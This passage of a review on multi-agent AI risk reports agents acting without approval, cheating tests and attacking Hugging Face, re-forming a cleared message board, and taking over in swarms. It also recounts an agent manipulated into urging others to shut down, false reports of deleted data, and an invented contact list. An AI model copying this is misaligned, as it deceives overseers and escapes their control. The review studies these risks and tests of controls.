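An agent waits only when it is uncertain. With $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=1$, it waits if it expects a benefit between −0.5 and 0.5. It acts without asking if the expected benefit is higher, and switches itself off if it is lower.

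In the group version, all the agents choose at the same time without communicating. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if it would wait when all the others were off. They judge the group by its equilibria, the combinations of choices where no agent would gain by changing only its own choice. A group is corrigible if all the agents waiting is an equilibrium and no equilibrium contains an agent that would do worse by waiting.

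In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagined two nations whose AI systems both detect a cyber threat. The table gives the first system's payoffs, and the second system's payoffs mirror them.

| First system's choice | Second system acts | Second system waits | Second system is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the second system is off, the first gets 5 by waiting for human oversight and 4 by acting without it, so it is individually corrigible. When both systems are on, they do best if both wait, which gives each 6. But if the first expects the second to act, it gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting, so acting together is also an equilibrium. A system will act once it thinks the other is more than two thirds likely to act. Both systems may therefore bypass human oversight because each expects the other to,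 even though neither objects to it.

The example in the published paper is more surprising than one involving rival nations, which might be expected to distrust each other. Two advertising agents work for the same firm and share the goal of profit. Each controls one campaign and can launch it without the marketing manager's approval. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 percent of the budget and the second 60 percent. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes chooses wrongly.

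Alone, each agent would wait, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. But if the first agent expects the second to launch, it also expects that waiting might lead the manager to run only the second agent's campaign, which it thinks would lose money. It then expects −0.18 from waiting and −0.10 from launching its own campaign and taking some of the budget, so it prefers to launch. The second agent also prefers to launch if the first does. The only equilibrium is for both to launch without asking.

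The result does not depend on the narrow margin between 0.49 and 0.48. By the paper's formula, launching together is still an equilibrium if the 0.48 in both beliefs is replaced by any number above 0.3, while each agent alone remains corrigible up to 0.5.

Corrigibility carries over to the group if the benefits of the agents' actions simply add up. The second campaign then contributes the same amount whatever the first agent does, so it cannot affect the first agent's choice. Otherwise, an agent's choice depends on how much its action adds once the other has acted. If running both campaigns brought a bonus of 0.15, an agent that expected 0.4 from its own campaign would count 0.55 and launch, because 0.55 is above the limit of 0.5.

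Agrawal and colleagues conclude that safe composition is a fragile special case. The guarantee is fragile, but a small bonus changes the behaviour only of agents already near the limit. An agent that expected 0.2 would count 0.35 with the bonus and still wait.

The proof also depends on the agents being able to override the manager and deferring only when they expect a better outcome from deferring. An agent would not fail in this way if it always waited for approval, whatever the others did, or if it could not launch anything without the manager's password. The model leaves out communication, and agents that could talk might agree either to wait or to act.

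### Group agents, bad settings and harmful structures

People who treat a collective as a threat can mean different things. Some think the group itself becomes an agent with goals. Others think that being in a group makes its members behave worse, or that a system of agents can do harm that none of them intends.

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a group can be an agent. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reviews the debate, including Peter French's 1979 argument that a corporation's rules combine its members' intentions into a decision of its own. Christian List and Philip Pettit later defined an agent as anything that represents how the world is, has aims for how it should be, and acts on both. Firms and courts can meet this definition without being conscious.

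A group's position can differ from the views of most of its members. For example, three agents must decide whether to release a program, which should go out only if it is both tested and secure. The first agent thinks it is both, the second thinks it is tested but not secure, and the third thinks it is secure but not tested. If they vote on each condition separately, each passes two to one, so the program goes out even though two of the three agents think it should not.

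Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in a group's members, and that people speak of a group's intentions only by analogy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a belief about the scorer, divided up the work and pursued a common aim, which comes close to what List and Pettit require of a group agent. But each agent had its own test to pass. It is useful to check whether the aim survives when the members change. The attackers' aim did, but the newcomers had similar tests and would probably have wanted the same information anyway.

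If a group setting causes an agent's bad behaviour, the agent should behave better when someone removes it from the group and clears its context. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that continue return with a full catch. The captains who obeyed now have a reason to ignore the next warning. Pierucci and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that would not deceive anyone on its own may join a coalition that does.

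Agents may also behave differently because they see themselves as part of a group. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* suggests that agents that call themselves a swarm may accept tasks from others, copy their methods and put the group's interests first. This fits some of the reasoning in the Hugging Face transcripts, but those agents may have adopted the name because they were already cooperating. Researchers could test whether the name affects behaviour by giving otherwise identical agents different names for their group.

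Harm without intent differs most from an ordinary threat model, because there may be no culprit to find. In 2021, Andrew Critch described a "production web" of companies that gradually hand their management to AI. The companies trade increasingly with one another, grow too fast for people to regulate, and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Replacing one company would not help, because another would take over its role. Critch calls such outcomes multipolar failures, because they involve many powerful systems instead of one.

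*Gradual Disempowerment*, published in 2025 by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues more broadly that institutions have less reason to serve people if AI does most of the work. Ordinary people have some influence over companies and states because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in others, for example when wealthy AI-run companies lobby for laws that suit them.

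Competition can produce this kind of change even if nobody wants the result. Suppose firms where people review every AI decision handle 90 percent of an industry's trade, but lose a tenth of their share each year to faster rivals. After ten years they handle about 31 percent. Every manager might prefer a rule that made all firms keep their reviewers, but without one, any firm that keeps its reviewers loses trade to firms that don't.

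The main objection to the argument for gradual disempowerment is that people would still have votes, property and courts, and that AI assistants loyal to their users could warn them and help them organise. The argument holds only if these protections weaken faster than people respond. It is a forecast about whole societies, so experiments with a few hundred agents can illustrate parts of it but cannot confirm it.

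### General intelligence as a patchwork

A collective could also reach dangerous levels of ability before any single model does. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task people routinely perform, could first appear as a network of narrower agents with complementary skills. They call this a patchwork AGI.

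Their example is a financial report. One agent finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third writes code to analyse them. A coordinating agent assigns the work and assembles the report, which none of the others could have produced alone. With enough specialists and a good way to find the right one, the network could handle almost any task.

Cost is the main reason to expect a patchwork of specialised agents. Few businesses will pay for the best model when a cheaper specialist does the job well enough, so a market for specialists develops. Common protocols help these agents find and hire one another. The network grows slowly if connecting agents remains expensive, but if it becomes cheap, the network's abilities could grow faster than the safeguards around it. A better program for assigning tasks could also improve the whole network at once without any change to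 the agents themselves.

A network of agents could develop dangerous abilities without anyone noticing, because there would be no launch and no single model to test. Every agent could pass its developer's test for dangerous abilities even if the network as a whole would fail. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for tasks that groups of agents routinely complete but no member can complete alone. Another sign would be a stable cluster of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. People might be part of the network too, doing narrow jobs that the agents assign them.

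Part of this case is already dated. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues could point out that most models managed only software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. Single models have since become much more capable, which leaves fewer gaps for a patchwork of agents to fill. The argument now depends more on cost, and on what happens if companies restrict access to their best models while weaker agents can still combine. Agents' poor record at pooling scattered facts also suggests that connecting specialists is not enough to make a network intelligent.

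### Whether groups have extra abilities

Anthropic's search for software vulnerabilities is a good test of whether a group can do more than its members. A group of 45 agents, which ran on Claude Mythos Preview and shared a forum, found 266 flaws, while isolated agents found 21. But the group used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code.

The group used roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw found, and the isolated agents used roughly 310,000. If we count only flaws found in code that both searched, the group used about 200,000 tokens per flaw, which Anthropic considers comparable to the isolated agents' figure. That 200,000 still includes tokens the group used to search other code.

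The group also missed nine of the 21 flaws that the isolated agents found. Its advantage came largely from working longer and choosing where to look. The choice of model mattered too. The same arrangement with Claude Opus 4.8 found just 41 flaws, although the comparison is fair only if both groups had similar resources.

Groups did much worse when their members' work had to fit together. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The games were all bad, with confusing controls and a pace that people could not follow. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

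The models differed in how they worked together. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 code changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both groups left most of their changes unfinished, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts mainly by each keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes. A threat model that assumes a thousand agents can do a thousand times as much as one would therefore exaggerate the danger for tasks of this kind.

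An attacker might gain more from a group than these experiments suggest. Anderson points out that many agents can act before defenders respond. If an attack takes 450 hours of work that can be split evenly among agents, one agent needs almost 19 days and 45 agents need ten hours. A defender who takes two days to react would stop the single agent but not the group. One agent can also tell another which kind of flaw to look for, which helps when an attack requires several flaws in different places. A group can therefore be more dangerous than its members even if it has no skill that they lack.

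### Takeover by a swarm

In AI safety, a takeover means AI systems gain control that people cannot win back. In the usual threat model, a scheming AI model has a lasting goal, behaves well during testing and waits for an opportunity. The agents that attacked Hugging Face do not fit this description, since they seem to have had little aim beyond passing their tests.

Anderson argues that agents like these are still dangerous because copies of a model tend to go wrong together. In the worst case, all the agents working on an AI company's code could attempt a takeover at once. Less directly, they could jointly sabotage work that the safety of later models depends on.

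Anderson also claims that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The argument starts from the idea that an agent looks for help when it gets stuck, and that ambitious agents get stuck more often. It loosely follows a post by Oak Hu and Alex Mallen, who think swarms are beginning to pose an indirect takeover risk.

Suppose 990 out of 1,000 agents have modest goals and get stuck 1 percent of the time, while the other ten have ambitious goals and get stuck 90 percent of the time. If stuck agents try to form a group to get help, about ten modest agents and nine ambitious ones will do so. Ambitious agents are then nearly half of those seeking a group, although they are only 1 percent of the total. If a better model gets stuck on modest goals only 0.1 percent of the time, ambitious agents become about nine in ten of those seeking a group.

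Goals could also change after a swarm has formed. An agent that acquires an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others, so its goal may spread further. When a company shuts down the swarms it finds, those that hide well or keep re-forming survive. Accounts of the survivors may enter the training data of later models and make swarms more likely.

Anderson accepts that the evidence for these steps is mixed. The agents on OpenAI's message board did look for help after getting stuck, but their aim stayed modest. An ambitious agent that looks for help may also not get it, because an agent with a modest goal has little reason to join a stranger unless its training has taught it to accept assignments. In the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, the idea that AI should dominate humans spread among only some models, and truly harmful actions were rare.

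The argument about survival also has a gap. Shutting down easily found swarms favours hidden and persistent ones, but a swarm can be very persistent about something trivial. OpenAI's agents re-established their message board after the company cleared it, but only to get help with a test. A simpler explanation for the board's return is that OpenAI kept giving similar agents the same impossible tasks.

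### Whether aligning the model is enough

Critics can reply that the problem in all these cases is the model. Agents that do not cheat have no reason to join a message board about cheating. The differences between models support this view. Groups of Mythos 5 agents nearly always ended the conflict over a shared server with a truce, and GPT-5.5 refused every offer to join a cartel. If training can make that much difference, a developer might do better to improve the model than to study how groups of agents behave.

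Another deflationary view is that ordinary security failures caused the Hugging Face attack. The writer Venkatesh Rao describes a dispute between people who see the attack as the start of a machine civilisation and sceptics who attribute it to exposed passwords and a badly isolated test. The security explanation is compatible with a collective one, because poor isolation allowed the agents to meet. But it suggests that the company could have prevented the attack without any theory of group behaviour.

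Both points apply well to the 2026 attack, since a model less inclined to cheat would probably have prevented most of it. They are weaker in general, because agents can cause problems without having a harmful goal. The two advertising agents wanted exactly what their manager wanted, but they launched without asking because they disagreed about the facts and expected the manager to make mistakes. The assistants that booked every table in town served their own users well.

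A developer also cannot align other people's agents. Bariach and Law agree that training safe agents is essential, but a careful agent may lose business to a careless one, as the boats that turned back did. Its owner may then replace it or loosen its instructions.

A stronger form of the objection defines alignment more broadly, so that an aligned agent would consider what happens if every other assistant books the same tables, and would hold back. Agents may be able to do this, and training them in groups could help. But an agent can take the others into account only if it knows enough about them. A developer can check that it does so only by testing it among other agents, so aligning a model in this broader sense includes studying the collective.

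### What a safety case must show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI companies have mostly argued that a model lacks a dangerous ability or a lasting harmful goal. But agents without a lasting harmful goal can still pick one up from their surroundings. Anthropic recognises this danger in its August 2026 risk report, though Anderson thinks it underestimates how many agents could fail at once.

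An average failure rate is not enough for a safety case, because it does not show how many agents could fail on the same day. The safety case also needs separate evidence about shared failures, including evidence that the AI monitors would not fail along with the agents they watch.

A company's claims about what its AI agents can do have to cover the group as the company will run it, with the same shared files, number of agents and working time. According to Anderson, the reports that companies publish with new models contain hardly any multi-agent tests. The only ones are Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

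The case should also show that people can stop the whole group. Testing that each agent obeys a shutdown command when alone is not enough, because the two nations' systems would also have passed that test. The company needs to know what an agent does when it expects the others to carry on, and whether notes or programs that agents leave behind could restart the behaviour after a shutdown.

Finally, the company has to state which agents the safety case covers. The company can describe its own agents in detail, but once they trade or share files with other companies' agents, its conclusions depend on assumptions about systems it does not control. If those assumptions are explicit, other people can check them and notice when they stop being true. For an open network with no operator, it is unclear who could write a safety case.

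## How collective risks are tested for and reduced

Testers can find out what interaction adds to a group's behaviour by keeping the agents the same and changing the conditions under which they interact. Pierucci and colleagues propose doing this in stages. Researchers pick a risk, such as herding, and specify the interaction rules they think produce it. They build a group that follows those rules, check whether the behaviour appears, and vary the conditions to see where it starts. They then test remedies in the same set-up and compare the results with data from real use. In one such experiment, agents read a news feed modelled on Moltbook. The researchers could change a story's number of likes separately from its position in the feed, since either might draw agents to the same story.

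### Designing the test

The conditions most worth varying are group size, network shape, the mix of models and the share of hostile or stubborn agents. Even four sizes, three networks, three mixes and four shares give 144 combinations, and running each one 20 times takes 2,880 runs, so most testers will have to start with the combinations closest to the planned use.

Each run counts as one observation, however many agents it contains, because the agents influence one another. If none of 20 runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent with the same confidence takes about 300 runs without a failure.

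As in the test for emergence, testers should compare the group with the same number of agents working separately. They should also compare it with a single agent given as many tokens as the whole group, which shows whether using a group was worthwhile.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with a few agents that can do little and expanding from there. They also suggest deliberately causing faults, such as delayed replies or a corrupted message, to see whether the group contains them or makes them worse. But agents and the links between them change after launch, so the results of even a careful test may no longer apply.

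### What to measure

| Measure | How to obtain it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Speed and direction of agreement | Count the rounds until 90 percent of agents agree, and record which option wins in each run. | Reporting only the speed, which hides agreement on a wrong answer |
| Reproduction number | Plant an idea in one agent and use message logs to count how many agents adopt it from each adopter. | Counting agents that would have had the idea anyway |
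| Correlation of errors | Give many separate agents the same contexts and count how many fail at once. | Giving every agent a different task |
| Synergy | Check whether the group's present state predicts its future better than its members do separately. | Treating a high score as a sign of good performance |

Synergy is the hardest of these to interpret. Riedl's number-guessing experiment, first reported in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), randomly assigned groups one of three kinds of instructions. According to Riedl and Rosas, groups with plain instructions showed strong synergy over time, but their members were poorly aligned with one another. Telling agents to think about what the others might do made the groups much more stable. A tester who looked only for synergy would have found it in the groups with plain instructions and might have missed their poor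 coordination.

Short runs can also produce misleading scores, because chance patterns look like information. Testers can shuffle the order of the records and recalculate the score to see how high it gets by chance.

### How 50 agents can mislead about 5,000

Suppose agents share a message board, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of posting a harmful shortcut. The board shows every post to 1 percent of the other agents, and a fifth of those that see the shortcut start using and reposting it.

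A company tests 50 agents for a day and repeats the test 20 times. There is a 90 percent chance that no agent posts the shortcut in any of the 20 runs. If one does, the post reaches an average of 0.5 agents, so the reproduction number is 0.1. The company concludes that the shortcut is rare and hardly spreads.

With 5,000 agents, at least one posts the shortcut on 39 percent of days. Each post now reaches 50 agents and ten of them adopt it, so the reproduction number is 10 and nearly every agent ends up using the shortcut. The individual agents are no different from those in the test. The reproduction number passes 1 at about 500 agents, so the company could have found the problem by planting the shortcut in groups of 50, 200 and 800.

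The example depends on each post reaching a fixed share of the group. If each post instead reached a fixed number of agents, the reproduction number would not rise with group size.

Small tests can also make a group look more united than a large one would be. GPT-4o agents choosing between k and z could be expected to agree fully only in groups of up to about 80, so researchers who tested 50 agents could wrongly conclude that 5,000 would also agree fully. When the choices are this simple, researchers can simulate the larger group with little computation, as Flint and colleagues did.

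### Tests in simulated workplaces

Some failures appear with only a few agents. Ma and colleagues simulated five kinds of office work with ten different models and analysed 1,158 runs. In the customer service example, the agents' combined credits exceeded the company's cap in 47 of 60 runs. Under more pressure to perform, agents paid out larger amounts and checked the customer's payment history less often.

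In another task, an agent passed requests to a specialist with access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached someone who had no right to see it. The specialist could have asked what the requester was allowed to see, but never did.

The researchers then used AI agents to find the cause of each failure, change the workflow and review the change. When they retested the repaired workflows, the original failures occurred in 3 of 100 runs. The repair for the restricted records sent the requester's permissions along with the request. There were no leaks in 20 runs with this repair, and the requesters still got answers.

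These results are promising, but the retests used only one model, and 20 runs for each repair are too few to rule out occasional failures. New audits of the repaired workflows also reported 30 other possible problems.

### A live trial with six agents

A simulated workplace contains only the situations its designers thought of. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues let twenty AI researchers interact with six agents for two weeks in February to see what else could go wrong, and encouraged them to try to break the agents. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. All six used OpenClaw, and each had its own virtual computer, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and memory files it could edit.

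One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the text. He later added special days with their own rules, including one that told Ash to try to get other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, but complied once the researcher had reworded the instructions. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too.

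Agents could also make one another overconfident. Two agents received an email from someone who claimed to be their owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. The agents correctly rejected the email, but they checked the claim by messaging that same Discord account, and each treated the other's agreement as further support. If an impostor had controlled the account, this check would not have detected it.

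In one case, an agent warned another that a researcher seemed to be probing their files. The second agent promised to be more careful, but Shapira and colleagues found no record of the promise in its memory files. An agent named Ash reported deleting a secret email that was still on the mail server. Because agents' own reports can be wrong, a test of a group has to check what happened to the files and accounts.

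People can also misread what a group of agents is doing. The owner of two agents thought they were stuck in an endless conversation and shut one down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. When researchers later told two agents to keep replying to each other, the agents continued for about an hour and then stopped on their own.

The trial shows that these failures are possible, but not how common they are, because Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate failure rates or record every failed attack. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people contact an agent directly. People prompted most of the agents' actions, and the trial had no matching set of isolated agents for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the behaviour came from interaction between agents.

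### What developers' evaluations cover

As Anderson points out, AI companies' reports on new models contain hardly any multi-agent tests. Vending-Bench Arena tests whether a few competing agents lie or fix prices, but it is too small to show how a behaviour would spread among thousands of agents or how many would fail at once. Separate Anthropic research from August 2026 is broader and includes groups of up to 80 agents.

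Some single-agent results matter for groups too. Reid and colleagues note that the report on Claude Fable 5 discusses the model's tendency to produce reasoning that people cannot easily follow. If agents reason or write to one another this way, a monitor that reads their messages becomes less useful.

A company also cannot fully test how its model will behave among other companies' agents. It can build stand-ins for those agents, but these reflect its guesses about how they behave. Reid and colleagues recommend shared test sites where each company enters its own agents, and note that several projects are developing such sites.

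### Limiting links and shared memory

Removing links between agents slows the spread of mistakes but also of useful information. If a false claim has a reproduction number of 1.6 and a useful bug fix has one of 3, halving every agent's contacts lowers these to 0.8 and 1.5. The claim dies out, but the fix reaches about 58 percent of agents instead of 94 percent. If the claim were the more contagious of the two, the same limit could stop the fix and let the claim spread.

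Fewer links can also make a group easier to manipulate, as they often did in the naming game.

Another option is to keep the links but restrict what passes along them. Reid and colleagues recommend structured forms for handing over work. In their example, a contractor asks a chatbot to book a trip. The chatbot sends a plain message to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. On a form, an empty box for the departure airport would have prompted the booking agent to request it. However, a form has no box for a fact nobody expected, such as the motorway planned beside a house that agents are considering.

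Shared files need similar care. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work together. While four agents were organising an event in 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked a Claude Sonnet agent to find the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. The four spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

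Labelling each file with its author and source would have helped the agents recognise the mistake. Labels interfere little with cooperation because agents can still share everything, but the labels work only if agents pay attention to them.

### Mixing models

The AI Village group included models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so mixing models did not prevent that mistake. Mixing models helps more when the danger is many copies of one model failing at once.

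Ma and colleagues' results give some support for using a different model as a checker, because a model that did well on one task often did badly on another. But on four of the five tasks, the main failure occurred with all ten models, so a checker may share the weakness it is supposed to catch.

Mixing models may also make cooperation harder. Agents running on different models may need to explain more to each other than the similar agents on OpenAI's message board did, and may find it harder to settle on the same solution to a conflict. How much this would reduce their useful work is unknown.

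### Identity and reputation

Agents need a way to check who they are dealing with. In the live trial, a researcher changed their Discord name to match that of Ash's owner. Ash detected the impersonation in the original channel because the account's permanent ID was different. But in a new private channel, it accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and gave the researcher administrative access. Storing the owner's permanent ID in Ash's instructions could have prevented this on Discord, though other services may not have such an ID.

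Ma and colleagues tested their fix for restricted records, so it is better evidence. It shows that verified permissions can prevent leaks without stopping the work, at least within one organisation whose systems already identify who is making each request.

Reputation is harder to rely on among strangers, because one agent can register four identities and use three to praise the fourth until it looks trustworthy. This is called a Sybil attack. Linking every identity to a verified person or company would expose the attack, but people would lose some privacy, and no widely trusted body issues such identities for agents.

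A reputation system also has to correct for language models' tendency to pass on praise more readily than criticism. Reid and colleagues know of no system in use that both corrects for this and resists fake identities. Even an accurate system could reduce useful cooperation, because newcomers have no record, while established agents attract more work and therefore more good reviews.

### Arbitration

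When agents have conflicting instructions, someone with authority over the task may need to decide between them. The agents that fought over a shared server often asked for such a decision once they had agreed to stop fighting. A safety lead can play a similar role within a team, but agents from different companies may have no common manager.

There is little direct evidence on how well arbitration works for agents. A simple test would be to repeat the server experiment, give the agents a person they could contact from the start, and count how often the agents still locked one another out.

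Arbitration also takes people's time. If 1,000 agents each ask for one decision a day and each decision takes five minutes, that is 83 hours of work a day, or about ten full-time staff. Overloaded reviewers may start approving everything. Reid and colleagues suggest planting known mistakes among the requests to see whether reviewers still catch them, and sending reviewers only the decisions that are risky or hard to reverse.

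For agreements between companies, they also suggest a period in which either side can cancel. Suppose a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and agrees to a price above the new limit. A cancellation period would let the buyer undo the purchase, but it would also delay every valid sale.

### Rate limits and circuit breakers

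Asking agents to show restraint is often not enough. Reid and colleagues cite simulations by Piatti and colleagues in which agents shared resources such as fish and pasture. Agents given neutral instructions usually depleted the resource quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. Pierucci and colleagues cite research in which instructions against collusion could fail when collusion was profitable, while rules enforced from outside the agents could reduce it.

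A rate limit can cause little delay. At Anthropic's job queue, limiting each program to one request a minute instead of 30 a second would have cut its requests by a factor of 1,800, and no job would have waited more than an extra minute to request a free place. Limiting messages is more disruptive because it also delays warnings and useful advice.

A circuit breaker pauses activity when the group as a whole crosses a threshold, for example when total spending or the number of agents doing the same thing rises suddenly. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping the threshold secret so that agents don't learn to stay just below it. The idea comes from stock exchanges, and there is not yet comparable evidence for large groups of language-model agents.

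The right threshold for pausing agents is also hard to find. If it is too low, false alarms stop useful work, and pausing 5,000 agents for an hour loses 5,000 hours of agent time. But the damage may be done before the pause begins if the threshold is too high.

### Who can impose these controls

In an August 2026 Gradient Institute report funded by Australia's industry department, Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three groups by who governs the agents. When one organisation runs all the agents, it can impose any of the controls itself. When several organisations share a system under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents, and the rest depends on contracts and shared technology. In an open environment, such as the public internet, there is no common authority.

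Agreed rules have to be very precise. In one of the report's examples, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads the same form as an order for 18 crates on 3 July. Both agents followed the agreed format, but their companies had never agreed on the unit or the order of day and month.

An organisation can also leave the first group without noticing. If it builds a service for human customers and one of them sends an agent, the service must deal with an agent the organisation does not control. Systems deliberately built from many cooperating agents were still rare in mid-2026 among the businesses the researchers interviewed.

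The report is most useful as a guide to who can act. It lists many possible controls but does not measure how well most of them work. It makes no policy recommendations and leaves legal questions to others.

Binding rules mostly apply to the people and companies behind agents. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places duties on those who provide or use AI systems, and competition law applies to firms whose agents set prices. It is often unclear how these general rules apply when many agents' reasonable actions combine to cause harm. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced an initiative on agent identity, authorisation and security, but any standards it produces will be binding only where a law or contract requires them.

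Some market rules apply to a whole population of agents. US stock exchanges must normally pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, whether people or programs are selling. This works because the trades pass through exchanges that regulators can order to stop. Agents on the open internet can move between platforms, and Reid and colleagues found no body with the authority to halt a failure across all of them. It is also unclear whether a platform that stopped everyone's agents in an emergency would have legal protection if the alarm was false.
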